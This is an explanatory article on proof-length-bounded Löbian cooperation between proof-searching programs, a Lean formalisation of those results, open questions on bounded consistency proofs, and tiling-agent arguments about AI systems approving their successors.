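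The work is hard because it involves two proofs, and the length of only one can be ignored. That one is the proof in S of the displayed implication, which doesn't change with k, so its length is a constant. Duclaux and colleagues can therefore show that the proof exists by reasoning about models, as Saitou and Noguchi did in Foundation, even though this method leaves its length unknown.

The proof of □_ℓ φ(k) is different, because the implication includes a bound on that proof's length. To show that the implication holds in a model, one has to show that a proof within the bound exists there, and the natural way is to construct one. The constructed proof has to name the original proof of φ(k), verify each of its steps and add up its length. It has to do this with formulas about addition and multiplication, and its number of symbols can't grow too fast with ℓ.

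The resulting bound P is a polynomial of degree 16. For large ℓ, doubling the length of the original proof may multiply the bound by 2^16 = 65,536. The actual figure could be much lower, since the theorem gives only an upper limit.

Duclaux and colleagues therefore don't need to assume that verification scales linearly, and their proof doesn't use abbreviations either. Even a polynomial of such high degree is enough, because the Löbian argument only requires verifying proofs whose length is at most some fixed power of lg k.

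The agents committed the 96,000 lines on five days, so the humans in charge can hardly have followed the argument line by line as it appeared. Anyone who trusts the proof therefore has to rely on the kernel's check.

### How the checked theorem differs from Critch's

The Lean theorem, which has the name `family_found` in the code, concerns any formula φ(k) of S with one free variable:

If S proves ∀k > k₁ (□_k φ(k) → φ(k)) for some number k₁, then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, φ(k) has a proof in S of length at most k.

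| | Critch | Lean theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Proof system | Any that meets the conditions | S |
| Length limit in the premise | f(k), for any f that grows fast enough | k |
| Cost of verifying a proof | A general function E, which f has to outgrow | A polynomial of degree 16, as a proved upper bound |
| Conclusion | One proof in S covers all k above the threshold | Each k above the threshold has its own proof of length at most k |
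| Level of checking | Paper proof | Full formal proof |

The Lean theorem's conclusion suits the agents better than Critch's, because bounded FairBot cooperates if a proof of length at most k exists, and the theorem provides one. To use Critch's conclusion, one still has to apply the general proof to a particular k and check that the resulting proof is within the length limit. But the Lean theorem gives a separate proof for each k, which doesn't by itself give a single proof in S that covers them all.

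The Lean theorem fixes the limit at k, but it can also be applied to some smaller limits, such as the ⌊k/2⌋ in the paper proof that the agent CIMCIC cooperates with Bounded FairBot. Suppose that S proves □_⌊k/2⌋ p(k) → p(k) for all k, and let k = 3j. For large j, a proof of p(3j) with j symbols is well within the limit of ⌊3j/2⌋, even after adding a few lines to write 3j as a numeral. So S proves □_j p(3j) → p(3j) for all large j, and the Lean theorem applies with j in the role of k. The same argument works for k = 3j + 1 and k = 3j + 2, so it covers every large k.

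The fixed limit also avoids the problem of proving in S how fast f grows. Levine reports that the language model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof, probably this problem. The gap led Critch to correct the theorem's hypothesis in July 2026.

There seems to be no Lean proof of Critch's robust cooperation criterion, the theorem about agents with different code and different limits. Duclaux and colleagues list the Lean names of their main results, and the criterion isn't among them. Their match results also give both players the same k, with no extra symbols for an opponent whose code is long. The criterion's proof uses a function f that grows more slowly than k. A substitution like k = 3j might deal with that, but someone would have to work it out and check it.

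### How large the threshold might be

The Lean theorem gives no value for k₂, but the high degree of P suggests that a threshold derived from this proof could be enormous.

For example, suppose all constants are 1 and the inner proof, which S has to verify during the argument, has length (log₂ k)². The verification has to fit within k symbols.

| Cost of verifying n symbols | Condition | k has to exceed |
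|---|---|---|
| n | (log₂ k)² < k | 16 |
| n² | (log₂ k)⁴ < k | 2^16 = 65,536 |
| n^16 | (log₂ k)^32 < k | 2^256, or about 10^77 |

Substituting k = 2^256 confirms the last row, since log₂ k is then 256 = 2^8, and its 32nd power is 2^256, which equals k. Beyond that point, k grows faster than (log₂ k)^32. The inner proof has only 256² = 65,536 symbols at this point. The limit has to be so large because the argument allows for the worst case under the degree-16 bound.

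Setting the constants to 1 hides another source of large thresholds. In the paper proof, an intermediate length limit also has to exceed 2N, where N is the length of one fixed general proof. If verification grows as the 16th power of a proof's length, k has to exceed (2N)^16, which is about 6.6 × 10^100 when N is a million (again an invented figure). If it grows linearly, a k of a few million would be enough.

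These numbers are limits above which a particular argument works, not estimates of when two real copies of Bounded FairBot start to cooperate. The agents might find a shorter proof at a much smaller k. We know for certain only that the true threshold is at least the length of the sentence to be proved.

Running the Lean proof through a program would not give a number either, because the proof appeals to the completeness theorem, which shows that proofs exist without giving their lengths. Someone would have to replace each appeal with an explicit proof, or at least bound the length of one. Levine asks more generally how many symbols a proof of the conclusion of Löb's theorem needs if the premise has a proof of k symbols. An answer with explicit constants for one standard system would make it possible to calculate a sufficient limit for the agents.

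### What the library proves about matches

Duclaux and colleagues study the matches between twelve programs. Of the 78 pairings, including each program against itself, they decide 69. The other nine depend on an open question about the length of consistency proofs.

Of the 69 pairings the library decides, 21 don't need the bounded Löb theorem, because neither program searches for proofs. These are the pairings among CooperateBot, DefectBot and four programs that simulate their opponent to choose an action, and deciding them only requires working through the programs' instructions. The library decides 48 of the other 57 pairings, in which at least one program searches for proofs.

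Many of those 48 don't need Löb's theorem either. Bounded FairBot defects against DefectBot for every k, because "DefectBot cooperates" is false and S proves only true statements. S has one fixed proof that CooperateBot cooperates with Bounded FairBot for all k, and applying it to a particular k adds little more than the length of the numeral for k. Bounded FairBot therefore cooperates with CooperateBot once k is large enough. Löb's theorem becomes necessary when a program searches for a proof of a statement whose truth depends on whether that search succeeds, as when Bounded FairBot plays itself.

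### Bounded FairBot against CupodBot

CupodBot ("Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection") is Bounded FairBot with C and D exchanged throughout. How it plays against Bounded FairBot had been an open problem since 2022.

When proof length is unlimited, the world-by-world method gives an immediate answer. At world 0 every search succeeds, so FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. From world 1 onward both searches fail, so FairBot defects and CupodBot cooperates.

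With a length limit, soundness rules out only one of the four outcomes, the one where Bounded FairBot cooperates and CupodBot defects. Ruling out mutual cooperation requires showing that Bounded FairBot finds no proof that CupodBot cooperates. CupodBot cooperates only if its own search fails, so a proof that it cooperates would have to show that the search fails. Nobody knows in general how short such a proof can be. Ruling out mutual defection is difficult for the same reason, with the roles reversed.

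Duclaux and colleagues avoid the question of length by using the symmetry between the two programs. They call the exchange of C and D *transposition*.

1. Take any proof in S and exchange c_C and c_D throughout. PA's axioms don't contain these constants, and the rules of logic treat all constants alike. The action axiom turns into its mirror image, which S also has as an axiom. The result is therefore a valid proof, and it has the same length because every symbol counts as one.
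2. A proof of "CupodBot plays C against Bounded FairBot" therefore becomes an equally long proof of "Bounded FairBot plays D against CupodBot", and vice versa. These are exactly the statements that the two programs look for. With the same k, either both searches succeed or both fail.
3. If both succeeded, Bounded FairBot would play C and CupodBot would play D. But Bounded FairBot's search would have found a proof that CupodBot plays C, which would be false. Since S proves only true statements, both searches fail.
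4. Bounded FairBot therefore plays D and CupodBot plays C, for every k.

Step 2 requires care about how sentences refer to programs. A sentence of S would normally refer to a program by its code number, which doesn't change when two constants are exchanged. So a sentence about Bounded FairBot would still be about Bounded FairBot after the exchange, when it should be about CupodBot.

The solution is to build the constants into the programs' names. Suppose Bounded FairBot has code 50 and CupodBot has code 70. Let reval(u, w, x) be the code of the program obtained from program x by replacing each action value 0 with u and each action value 1 with w. Bounded FairBot's name is reval(c_C, c_D, 50), and CupodBot's name is reval(c_D, c_C, 50). If c_C is 0 and c_D is 1, the first expression leaves program 50 unchanged and the second swaps its actions, which gives program 70. Exchanging c_C and c_D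 turns each name into the other.

Since two copies of Bounded FairBot cooperate, the same symmetry also shows that two copies of CupodBot defect for large k, with no need for another Löbian argument.

The proof about CupodBot settles the match only for the proof system S, and Duclaux and colleagues claim no more than that. They designed S to be symmetric. Its action axiom does not fix which action is 0. S includes the axiom in both orders because deriving one from the other, though possible, would take extra steps. The symbol count and the programs' names are also symmetric.

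A small asymmetry would break the argument. In a system where the mirror image of a proof can be one symbol longer than the original, bounded FairBot might find a proof of exactly k symbols that CupodBot cooperates, while the mirror-image proof, at k + 1 symbols, is too long for CupodBot to find. Both programs would then cooperate, and the four steps don't rule this out. The argument also needs both players to have the same limit, for much the same reason. The open problem concerned an unspecified extension of PA, so a version of it remains open for systems without this symmetry. Still, it would be surprising if the typical outcome depended on such details of notation.

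### The earlier workshop paper, and the lack of an outside check

*Proving Your Way to Cooperation* is the other Lean formalisation of agents with a length limit. Levine attributes it to Duclaux, Formenti, Cobben, Schölkopf and Jin, who all also wrote the later preprint, and lists its venue as a workshop on AI for mathematics at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference.

The earlier library has nine programs, which makes 45 pairings. Its developers wrote proofs of the outcomes by hand and had Lean check them. They then built an automated pipeline that turns a plain-language description of a strategy into theorems about its matches, with proofs. On its own, the pipeline proved 40 of the 45 outcomes again. This is evidence about how much of the work language models could do, but it adds little support for the theorems, which already had checked proofs.

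Those checked proofs may rest on weaker foundations than the later ones. Levine credits the workshop paper with a Lean proof of a version of Critch's theorem "in a bespoke proof calculus". This suggests that the group proved a bounded Löb theorem for a purpose-built formal system rather than for PA. Such a system can include bounded inner necessitation, or something close to it, as a basic rule, which removes the need to write the 96,000 lines. Levine doesn't specify the calculus's rules. A cautious rating for the workshop paper's Löbian results is therefore "conditional formal proof", on the condition that PA or a similar theory satisfies those rules.

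Levine wrote in September 2026 that Löbian cooperation "has now been machine-checked", citing only the workshop paper. For agents that search for proofs in an extension of PA, the evidence for this claim appeared in the later preprint.

Duclaux and colleagues don't cite the workshop paper, so it is unclear how much code the two libraries share. Even if they share none, the same people built both, so neither is an independent check of the other. The developers themselves reported the line counts, the absence of extra axioms and the 69 decided pairings, and nobody outside the group appears to have published a rebuild of either library.

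An outsider should be able to rebuild the later one. The preprint's supplementary material includes the code and a guide that matches each statement, table and figure to the theorem or script behind it. The outsider would need to compile the code against the same version of Foundation and use Lean to list the axioms `family_found` depends on. They would then need to read the ten definitions to check that the theorem matches the preprint's claim.

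## Does PrudentBot still cooperate when its proof search is bounded?

Nobody knows whether bounded PrudentBot cooperates with bounded FairBot, or even with a copy of itself. PrudentBot cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects against DefectBot because its proof search fails, and how long a proof of that failure must be is an open question in logic.

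Critch and colleagues listed the existence of a bounded PrudentBot as an open problem in 2022. It interested them because it might drive CooperateBots out of a population, which would make it harder for DefectBots to survive. They thought existing methods might make the design easy, but that it might also need new general theory. It turned out to be easy to write the agent down but harder to work out how it plays.

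### One budget for both tests

Duclaux and colleagues give bounded PrudentBot a single limit k. The bot cooperates if it can prove in their system S, within k symbols, both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

For every k, the soundness of S guarantees that this agent, like the unbounded one, is unexploitable and defects against CooperateBot.

The Lean library covers its matches against fourteen programs, including itself, for all sufficiently large k. PrudentBot's action comes first in the table.

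| Opponent | If the decisive proof is too long | If it fits within k |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot, DBot, CupodTrollBot, DupocTrollBot | D, C | no such condition |
| DefectBot, DIMCID, OBot, TitForTatBot | D, D | no such condition |
| Bounded FairBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot itself | D, D | C, C |
| EBot | D, C | C, C |
| CupodBot, DIMDID | D, C | D, D |

The first two rows don't depend on the open question. DBot simulates its opponent against DefectBot and does the opposite, so it cooperates with DefectBot and fails PrudentBot's test. TitForTatBot simulates its opponent against CooperateBot and copies the opponent's move, so it cooperates with bounded FairBot but defects against PrudentBot, because PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot. In the last row, PrudentBot defects either way, and the open question is whether its opponent's own search succeeds.

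PrudentBot and FairBot either both cooperate or both defect. If PrudentBot finds the proofs it searches for, it cooperates, and by soundness FairBot does too. If it doesn't, it defects, so "PrudentBot cooperates" is false and FairBot, unable to prove it, also defects. Two copies of PrudentBot run the same code on the same input, so their actions always match. Neither argument establishes whether the bots cooperate or defect.

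### What it costs to prove that a search failed

Suppose the proof length limit, k, is a million symbols. FairBot defects against DefectBot because no proof within that limit shows that DefectBot cooperates. PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists, and its own proof must fit within the same limit. It could in principle rule out every candidate one by one, but *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017) points out that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the length limit. PrudentBot therefore needs a much shorter argument.

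Duclaux and colleagues show that a short enough argument doesn't always exist. Their example, AntiBot, searches for a proof, at most k symbols long, that it plays D against itself. If it finds one, it plays C. Otherwise, it plays D.

1. Suppose that such a proof exists. Then AntiBot finds it and plays C. But S proves only true statements, so AntiBot plays D. This is a contradiction, so there is no such proof.
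2. AntiBot's search therefore fails, and it plays D. The statement it was looking for is true but has no proof of at most k symbols.
3. Now suppose that whenever a search with limit k fails, S can prove within k symbols what the program does as a result. For AntiBot, that would be a proof that it plays D, which step 1 rules out.

This doesn't settle PrudentBot's case, because AntiBot searches for a proof about itself, while FairBot searches for one about DefectBot. There may be a shorter proof that FairBot's search fails.

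It can only be so much shorter, though. If S had a proof of a contradiction slightly shorter than k, one more step would turn it into a proof of whatever FairBot was looking for, so the search would succeed. A k-symbol proof that the search fails therefore gives a proof of about k + (log k)² symbols that S has no contradiction of length up to about k − log k, ignoring constant factors in the small terms.

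### The bounded consistency problem

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no proof in S of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's second theorem, S can't prove this for all n at once, but it can prove Con(n) for any particular n, because a finite check is enough. Duclaux and colleagues use "the bounded consistency problem" to mean the question of whether S has a proof of Con(n) that is about n symbols long.

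In 1979, Harvey Friedman proved that such proofs need at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than 0 that depends on the theory, and asked whether a polynomial number is enough. Pudlák (1986), in *On the length of proofs of finitistic consistency statements*, found that a polynomial number is enough for many theories.

Pudlák (2016) explains in *Incompleteness in the finite domain* that the lower bound comes from a sentence similar to AntiBot's. Let δ(n) be a sentence that means "I have no proof of at most n symbols". It is true, so any proof of it has more than n symbols. If δ(n) had a proof of at most n symbols, S could verify that proof, and the result would contradict δ(n). So if S has no contradiction up to the length that this verification takes, δ(n) holds. This reasoning has a short proof in S, so the consistency statement can't have a proof much shorter than n symbols.

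The strength of the bound depends on how efficiently S can verify proofs. The Lean library limits the resources this takes by a polynomial of degree 16, which gives an exponent ε of about 1/16 in the argument. When n is a million, n^(1/16) is about 2.4, so the bound excludes almost nothing.

The upper bound comes from arguing that every line of a proof of n symbols is true, and that a contradiction isn't. S can't define truth for all of its own formulas, but it can define truth for the formulas in such a proof, because their complexity is limited. Pudlák estimated how many symbols it takes to write out this definition and prove that it works.

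| Setting | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| PA and standard set theory | n^ε | a polynomial in n |
| Certain finitely axiomatised theories, with a rule for naming objects | a constant times n/(log n)² | a constant times n |

With the rule in the second row, one can name an object that has some property and then use the name without repeating the property. These sharper bounds may not apply to S, because S has infinitely many axioms and every sequent in it includes the assumptions written out. The first row also needs some care, because Pudlák allows an earlier line to be reused, while a proof in S is a tree, so the line must be proved again each time.

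Even the second row would leave the outcome of PrudentBot's match undecided, because the bounds allow both a proof of n/2 symbols, which would fit its budget, and a proof of 10n symbols, which would not.

### Which new bounds would settle the match

A better lower bound on the length of proofs of Con(n) could settle the question. If every such proof is longer than n by more than a large enough multiple of (log n)², then PrudentBot's second test fails against FairBot for every large k, and both agents defect.

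An upper bound of about n would not be enough to show that FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate. The small terms matter, because a proof of k + 1 symbols is already too long. Another problem is that FairBot has to prove that PrudentBot cooperates, which includes proving that PrudentBot's second search succeeds. If PrudentBot's proof had k/2 symbols and FairBot had to verify it step by step, the known bound on the length of that verification would far exceed k.

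FairBot could avoid this if S had a general proof that PrudentBot's second search succeeds for every large k. Applying that proof to a particular k would take few extra steps, and the bounded Löb theorem could then complete the proof of cooperation. So cooperation seems to require both that Con(n) has a short proof for each n and that S has a short proof that those proofs exist.

### Would a stronger second test help?

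The unbounded PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot only because it runs its second test in PA+1 instead of PA. Bounded PrudentBot uses one theory for both tests, so in that respect it looks more like Weak PrudentBot, the variant that defects against every modal agent. The difference is that S can prove Con(n) for each n, whereas PA can't prove its full consistency in a proof of any length.

A bounded search could use a theory other than S, although Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget". Their statement is true of their own programs, which all search for proofs in S. Let S+1 be S with the added axiom that S is consistent. Pudlák notes that a theory with such an axiom can prove each instance Con(n) in a number of symbols logarithmic in n. A PrudentBot that ran its second test in S+1 would find its proof easily, and FairBot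 could verify it within its budget. The bounded Löb theorem should then give mutual cooperation for large k, much as in the unbounded case, but none of these works carries out the proof. This agent is arguably the more faithful version of PrudentBot.

The alternative is to keep S and give the second search a larger limit K. An exhaustive check that FairBot's search fails would fit if K grew exponentially with k. One might expect FairBot to have trouble again, since it would have to prove within k symbols that a proof far longer than k exists. But S can reason by cases:

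- If FairBot's search against DefectBot fails, the exhaustive check is the proof that PrudentBot needs.
- If the search succeeds, S proves that DefectBot cooperates. S also proves that DefectBot defects, so it is inconsistent and proves everything, including the statement PrudentBot needs.

The proof exists in either case, and S can establish this without knowing which case holds. Self-play seems no harder. PrudentBot defects against DefectBot because its first search, which still has the small limit k, fails. A larger second budget therefore seems to restore cooperation, but this is only a sketch, and the question remains open until someone proves it with all the lengths worked out.

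No fixed K would work against every FairBot, because the larger the opponent's budget, the longer it takes to certify that its search fails. The opponent's theory also matters. If FairBot searched for proofs in a theory that proves the consistency of S, PrudentBot would have to prove in S that this stronger theory has no short contradiction. Pudlák conjectures that such proofs can't have polynomial length. The conjecture implies P ≠ NP, so proving it would be very hard.

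### What the Lean library proves

The same difficulty leaves nine pairings undecided among the library's twelve main programs, which don't include PrudentBot. In each, one player is bounded FairBot or CIMCIC, the agent that looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. The simplest case is FairBot against CupodTrollBot, which cooperates unless it proves that its opponent is CupodBot. FairBot isn't CupodBot, so CupodTrollBot's search fails and it cooperates for every k. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove within k symbols that this search fails, and otherwise it defects.

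The outcome of CIMCIC against CupodBot, another open problem from 2022, depends on two such proofs. If CIMCIC finds its proof, both cooperate. Otherwise, CupodBot cooperates unless it can prove that CIMCIC defects. The library contains proofs of what happens in each case, but not of which case occurs.

Duclaux and colleagues first assume that the decisive proofs are too long for the bounded search to find, then repeat the analysis with the opposite assumption. In a population of eight programs, the outcomes of two pairings depend on which assumption is used. All 1,000 simulated populations reached full cooperation under the first assumption, and 959 did under the second.

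Duclaux and colleagues say that their definition of PrudentBot answers the 2022 question "by construction", and it does show that such an agent can be written down. For PrudentBot against FairBot and against itself, the library contains full formal proofs that both agents cooperate if the decisive proof fits within k and that both defect if it doesn't. There is no proof, in the library or on paper, that this PrudentBot cooperates with itself for large k. Barasz and colleagues' claim that their theorems extend to bounded agents assumed the right parameters, and a single shared budget may be the wrong choice.

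## Has the Löbian obstacle, or any tiling-agent argument, been machine-checked?

Proof assistants have checked the logic behind the Löbian obstacle, but apparently not its claim about agents. Most proposed ways around it still rely on proofs that haven't been machine-checked. FairBot and PrudentBot search for proofs about an opponent, whereas a tiling agent searches for proofs about a successor it might build or a later version of itself.

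Yudkowsky and Herreshoff introduced tiling agents in 2013, after refining the idea at two MIRI workshops. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the forum post that announced their draft, describes agents whose decision systems approve building highly similar agents with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles. Abram Demski defined tiling more broadly in *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), where a set of properties tiles if, when predecessor and successor both have them, no self-modification will change them.

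### The obstacle, step by step

Suppose an agent reasons in a theory T, such as PA, and has a goal G, such as "the reactor never overheats". For each action b, let do(b) be the sentence "b happens". The agent takes b only if T proves do(b) → G.

One available action is to switch on a successor with the same theory, goal and rule. The agent tries to show that whatever the successor does will serve G, without working out the successor's actions in advance.

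1. The agent can read the successor's code, so T proves that if the successor does b, then □(do(b) → G).
2. The agent needs do(b) → G itself, for every b that the successor might choose.
3. To get from the first to the second, T has to prove □(do(b) → G) → (do(b) → G).
4. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only if it already proves do(b) → G.

The successor's careful rule therefore doesn't help the agent. Suppose b would melt the reactor, and T can prove this. T then proves do(b) → G only if it proves that the successor won't do b. The successor won't do b because its search finds no proof that b is safe. But T can't prove that a search for proofs in T fails without proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So even if T is sound, the agent has to reject a perfectly safe successor, including an exact copy of itself.

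This rules out one way for a program to approve a successor. The program could instead approve only exact copies of its own source code, as CliqueBot does, but it would then reject a copy with one line rewritten. It could also predict everything a simple successor will do, but that is hardly possible if the successor is more capable.

When proofs are limited to k symbols, Löb's theorem no longer rules out approval, because a theory can prove □_k φ → φ for any fixed k. But if the agent has the same limit as its successor, its own proof must also fit within k symbols. For the action that melts the reactor, this requires roughly a k-symbol proof that the theory has no contradiction of up to k symbols. Whether such a proof exists is the same open question that leaves bounded PrudentBot's matches undecided.

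Pudlák's polynomial upper bound suggests that an agent could at least approve successors with a much smaller limit. If certifying a limit of n took n² symbols, an agent with a limit of a trillion could approve a successor with a limit of a million. The next two generations would have limits of 1,000 and about 31.

### What the mechanised Löb theorem covers

The logical core of the obstacle is Löb's theorem itself, which has a full formal proof in Lean for PA and similar theories. Putting do(b) → G in place of φ takes one line, and so does adding the agents' vocabulary:

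```
theorem obstacle {Action Sentence : Type}
    (box : Sentence → Sentence)
    (imp : Sentence → Sentence → Sentence)
    (Provable : Sentence → Prop)
    (loeb : ∀ φ, Provable (imp (box φ) φ) → Provable φ)
    (does : Action → Sentence)
    (goal : Sentence)
    (trust : ∀ b, Provable
      (imp (box (imp (does b) goal)) (imp (does b) goal))) :
    ∀ b, Provable (imp (does b) goal) :=
  fun b => loeb (imp (does b) goal) (trust b)
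```

As with the short FairBot theorem, Foundation's proof could replace the hypothesis "loeb". The result would still not be about agents, because "Action" can be any type and "does" can be any function from it to sentences.

Formalising the claim about agents requires defining a successor as a program and defining what it means for an action to start one. It also requires a goal that covers everything later generations do, and a rule that connects each agent's actions to its proof search. The phrase "by the direct route" is harder to formalise because it describes a way of arguing. A formal theorem would have to be about a particular agent and state that T can't prove that agent safe.

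The closest existing framework is the Lean library by Duclaux and colleagues, where one could read C as "I accept this program as my successor" and D as "I refuse". But programs in this library can only try to prove statements about particular programs. The library's language would need quantifiers over programs before its agents could reason about safety across generations, which concerns every possible chain of successors.

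### Successors with weaker theories

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's simplest way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory than its predecessor's. PA+3 proves that PA+2 is consistent, PA+2 proves that PA+1 is consistent, and so on down to PA.

Consistency is enough for some goals, such as that X never happens, where a computer could recognise X if it did. If "X never happens" were false, even PA could verify a counterexample by calculation, so a theory that had proved the sentence would contradict itself. Anyone who knows that a theory is consistent can therefore trust its proofs of such sentences.

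An agent that uses PA+3 can therefore approve a successor that uses PA+2, which can approve one that uses PA+1, which can approve one that uses PA. The agent that uses PA can't approve a successor by this method. Starting with all the theories PA+n combined would let the first agent choose the length of the chain, but the chain would still end. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that approved it, which is a drawback for an agent trying to improve itself.

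Benja Fallenstein found a sequence of theories that never runs out. Let T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on each consist of PA and one extra axiom. The extra axiom of Tₙ is:

If no number up to n codes a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent.

ZFC is the standard set theory, and nobody expects to find a contradiction in it. For any particular n, Tₙ can prove by calculation that no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZFC. Each theory in the infinite sequence therefore proves that the next is consistent.

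The argument that every theory in this sequence is consistent uses a model of ZFC. If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it can't prove its own consistency, so it has a model in which "ZFC is inconsistent" holds. In that model some number m, larger than every ordinary number, codes a contradiction. From m onwards the extra axioms have a false premise and add nothing to PA, so those theories are consistent in the model. Working backwards from m, the extra axiom of each earlier theory is also true in the model, so all the theories are consistent there. A real contradiction in some Tₙ would also appear in the model, so there isn't one. The extra axioms are therefore true and every Tₙ is sound.

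One drawback is that each theory trusts the next only for goals of the form "this never happens". The reference to ZFC is also unrelated to the agent's task. It only supplies a stopping point that is never reached but that PA can't rule out.

### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, also from 2013, shows why trust can't extend to every goal in an infinite sequence of agents. The agents, one for each day, have to make sure that one of them eventually presses a button. The agent for day n reasons in the theory Tₙ. It waits if Tₙ proves that a later agent will press the button, and otherwise it presses.

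Let T₀, T₁, T₂, … be any sequence of theories that a program can list, each containing PA. Suppose also that for every n and every sentence φ, Tₙ proves "if Tₙ₊₁ proves φ, then φ".

1. Tₙ proves that tomorrow's agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If tomorrow's agent waits, Tₙ₊₁ proves that somebody will press the button later still. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, Tₙ proves that in this case too somebody presses it.
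3. Tₙ therefore proves that somebody will press the button after day n, so today's agent waits.
4. The same holds on every day, so nobody ever presses the button.

Every theory in the sequence proves something false, so no program can list an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each trusts the next for all sentences. This limit is separate from the Löbian obstacle because no theory in the argument trusts itself. It does not apply to Fallenstein's sequence because "somebody will press the button" is not a "never" sentence.

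The mathematician Nik Weaver took another approach in the same year. He extended PA with a new predicate, "assertible", that is not defined in terms of proof search, and considered agents that may act when they can assert that doing so is right. Any such system whose arithmetical theorems are true affirms its own soundness in a sense, but it can't contain the general law that everything assertible is true, because a version of the liar paradox would follow.

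### Parametric polymorphism

Fallenstein also had the idea of letting every generation use the same theory, with a number in it that works like a countdown. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's paper presents it under the name parametric polymorphism. The theory T has an extra constant, κ, which stands for some natural number that T doesn't specify. For every formula φ(κ), T has the axiom:

If κ > 0 and T proves φ(κ), then φ(κ − 1).

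The agents' goal is that nothing goes wrong in the next κ steps. Suppose an agent takes one safe step and hands over to a successor with the same theory and goal. The successor acts only on a proof that nothing will go wrong in the κ steps after the handover. By the axiom, the first agent can conclude that nothing will go wrong in the κ − 1 steps after the handover. Its own safe step brings the total to κ, which is what it had to prove. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. The first agent can therefore approve the successor, which can approve another in the same way.

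The theory is sound whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the extra axioms hold trivially because their premise is false. If κ is 1, they require T's theorems to hold for κ = 0, which the previous case shows. Each larger value of κ follows from the one below it in the same way.

An agent that had to get the button pressed within κ steps would press it at once, because waiting would have to succeed for every value of κ, including 0, when no time is left. The countdown therefore prevents procrastination, but the agents can guarantee safety only for κ steps. T can't even prove that κ is greater than 0, because that would prove T's own consistency. A designer has to assume, outside T, that κ is large enough.

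LessWrong's *Tiling agents*, an index of forum posts, lists a 2014 version of parametric polymorphism that uses transfinite numbers and a "very early draft" from 2015 on tiling with paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply everything. Fallenstein and a colleague later built a technique related to parametric polymorphism in HOL4.

### Payor's tiling result

James Payor described a simpler agent that approves itself in *Working through a small tiling result* (2025). He credits the idea to a forum user called Giles, who proposed it 13 years earlier. The post uses a puzzle from another user, cousin_it, in which somebody asks a program either whether it would like some chocolate or whether it accepts another program, Y, as its successor. The program should say yes to chocolate, and it should accept a broad range of successors as long as every later generation still says yes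 to chocolate.

Call X good if, in every chain of programs that starts with X and in which each accepts the next, every program takes the chocolate. The obvious design, Bot, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves that Y is good. Bot is itself good exactly when all the successors it accepts are good:

good(Bot) ↔ for every Y, □good(Y) → good(Y).

Let Y be a program that refuses chocolate. Then good(Y) is false, and T can prove this, so the right-hand side implies □⊥ → ⊥. If T proved that Bot is good, it would therefore prove its own consistency. So a consistent T doesn't prove that Bot is good, and Bot refuses to accept a copy of itself. This makes the Löbian obstacle a precise theorem about a particular agent, which would be a good target for a formal proof.

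The way out is to require a future proof of safety instead of safety itself. The new property, written good\* here, satisfies

good\*(X) ↔ X takes the chocolate and, for every Y, if X accepts Y then □good\*(Y).

The new agent, Bot\*, takes the chocolate and accepts Y if T proves good\*(Y). For Bot\* the second condition becomes "for every Y, if □good\*(Y) then □good\*(Y)", which is a tautology. So T proves good\*(Bot\*), and Bot\* accepts itself.

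Bot\* is also safe if T is sound. Every program it accepts is then good\*, so its successor takes the chocolate and accepts only programs that T proves good\*. Those programs are good\* too, and the same reasoning applies to every later successor. The people who switch Bot\* on have to believe that T is sound, but Bot\* doesn't have to prove it.

One commenter worried that good\* is defined in terms of itself, so many properties might satisfy the definition and two versions of Bot\* might not accept each other. The commenter soon withdrew the objection because Löb's theorem shows that all these properties are provably equivalent.

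Another claim in the post needs an extra condition. It is that Bot\* accepts every successor that Bot accepts, and therefore accepts Bot too. Payor works with bots whose answers are sentences that may be true or false, which allows the following pair:

- Y takes the chocolate if and only if T is consistent, and accepts no successors.
- X always takes the chocolate, accepts Y if and only if T is consistent, and accepts nobody else.

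T proves that X is good, because X accepts Y only when Y takes the chocolate. Bot therefore accepts X. But good\*(Y) is equivalent to the consistency of T, which T can't prove if it is consistent. In that case, X accepts a successor that T can't prove good\*. A sound T therefore can't prove good\*(X), so Bot\* rejects X.

Payor's proof sketch assumes that when X accepts Y, T can prove that it does. This is true of an actual program that accepts by eventually answering yes, since T can verify the calculation. The condition excludes the pair above, and Payor's comparison of the two bots then holds. Restricting X to such programs also lets PA express "X accepts Y" for a variable X, which the definition of good\* requires. PA has no general formula for the truth of X's answers, but it does have one for "this program eventually answers yes".

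Payor expects the argument to carry over to programs, so none of this undermines the main result. But a reader can easily miss the missing condition, while a proof assistant would have rejected the proof without it. Once the condition is added, a formal proof that Bot\* accepts itself should be short. Foundation already has the version of the diagonal lemma that could be used to construct good\*.

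Bot\* still rejects some safe successors. One is a program that accepts Y if T proves that T proves good\*(Y). If Y refuses chocolate, Bot\* would have to prove □□⊥ → □⊥ to accept this program, and by Löb's theorem T would then prove □⊥, which a sound T doesn't. PrudentBot had similar trouble with the two-box relative of FairBot. Payor calls the approach "quite brittle" because it works only where the successor is about to run another proof search, and says that it doesn't give the agent trust in its own theory.

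Payor's personal website describes work on notions of proof for which Löb's theorem fails and on a new programming language for checked proofs. It lists the tiling result among Payor's written pieces but doesn't mention a formal version.

### Agents that use probabilities

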